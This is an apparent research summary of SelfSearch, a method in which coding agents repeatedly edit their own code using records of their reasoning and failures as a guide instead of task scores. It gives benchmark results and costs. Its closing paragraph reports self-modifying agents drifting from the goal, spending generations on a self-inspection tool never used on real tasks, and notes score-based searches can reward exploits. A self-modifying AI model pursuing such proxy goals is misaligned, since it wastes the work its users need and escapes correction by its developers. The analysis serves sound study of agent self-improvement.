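In SelfSearch, Yang and colleagues replace task scores with records of an agent's reasoning, tool calls, errors and changes as it edits its own code. The edited agent then looks for difficulties in the latest records and edits itself again. Two lineages do this for ten generations and read each other's records. One lineage has instructions to develop missing capabilities, and the other has instructions to get better at changing its approach when something fails.

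For example, an agent that had trouble reading long records built a text-search tool with limited output. It later used the same tool to find related code and tests while fixing a bug in a real software project.

Yang and colleagues tested the last agent in each lineage without picking a winner by score. The table shows the average of the two lineages for each family of models:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6, start | GPT-5.6, evolved | DeepSeek V4, start | DeepSeek V4, evolved |
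|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.0% | 76.2% | 81.7% | 86.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 53.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.8% | 50.0% | 65.2% | 72.5% |

All six averages rose, although some gains amount to one or two tasks and each model family had only one search. Two searches that did use task scores achieved broadly similar results for between $7.53 and $12.35, while SelfSearch cost $6.52 with GPT models and $4.03 with DeepSeek models. Those two searches chose among their agents using only ten tasks, so their scores were very noisy. The comparison doesn't show that SelfSearch would match a search with a better test.

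A search that doesn't select agents by score can't favour those that scored well through luck or exploits. But it still relies on a proxy, because the agent's own judgement of what would be useful replaces the score. Yang and colleagues assume that the skills an agent needs to modify itself, such as inspecting code and diagnosing failures, are also the skills it needs for other tasks. The researchers' judgement also influences the search, since they refined the instructions by inspecting the edits made in pilot runs.

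This proxy can also diverge from the goal. The GPT agents had instructions to get better at improving agents. They spent several generations building and refining a tool for reading their own records, but never used it on any of the 269 benchmark tasks that the researchers inspected. Without scores, the search could not reject edits that made the agent worse at its real work. Programming is a favourable case for SelfSearch, because difficulties with editing code would be much weaker evidence of what a customer-service agent needs to improve.
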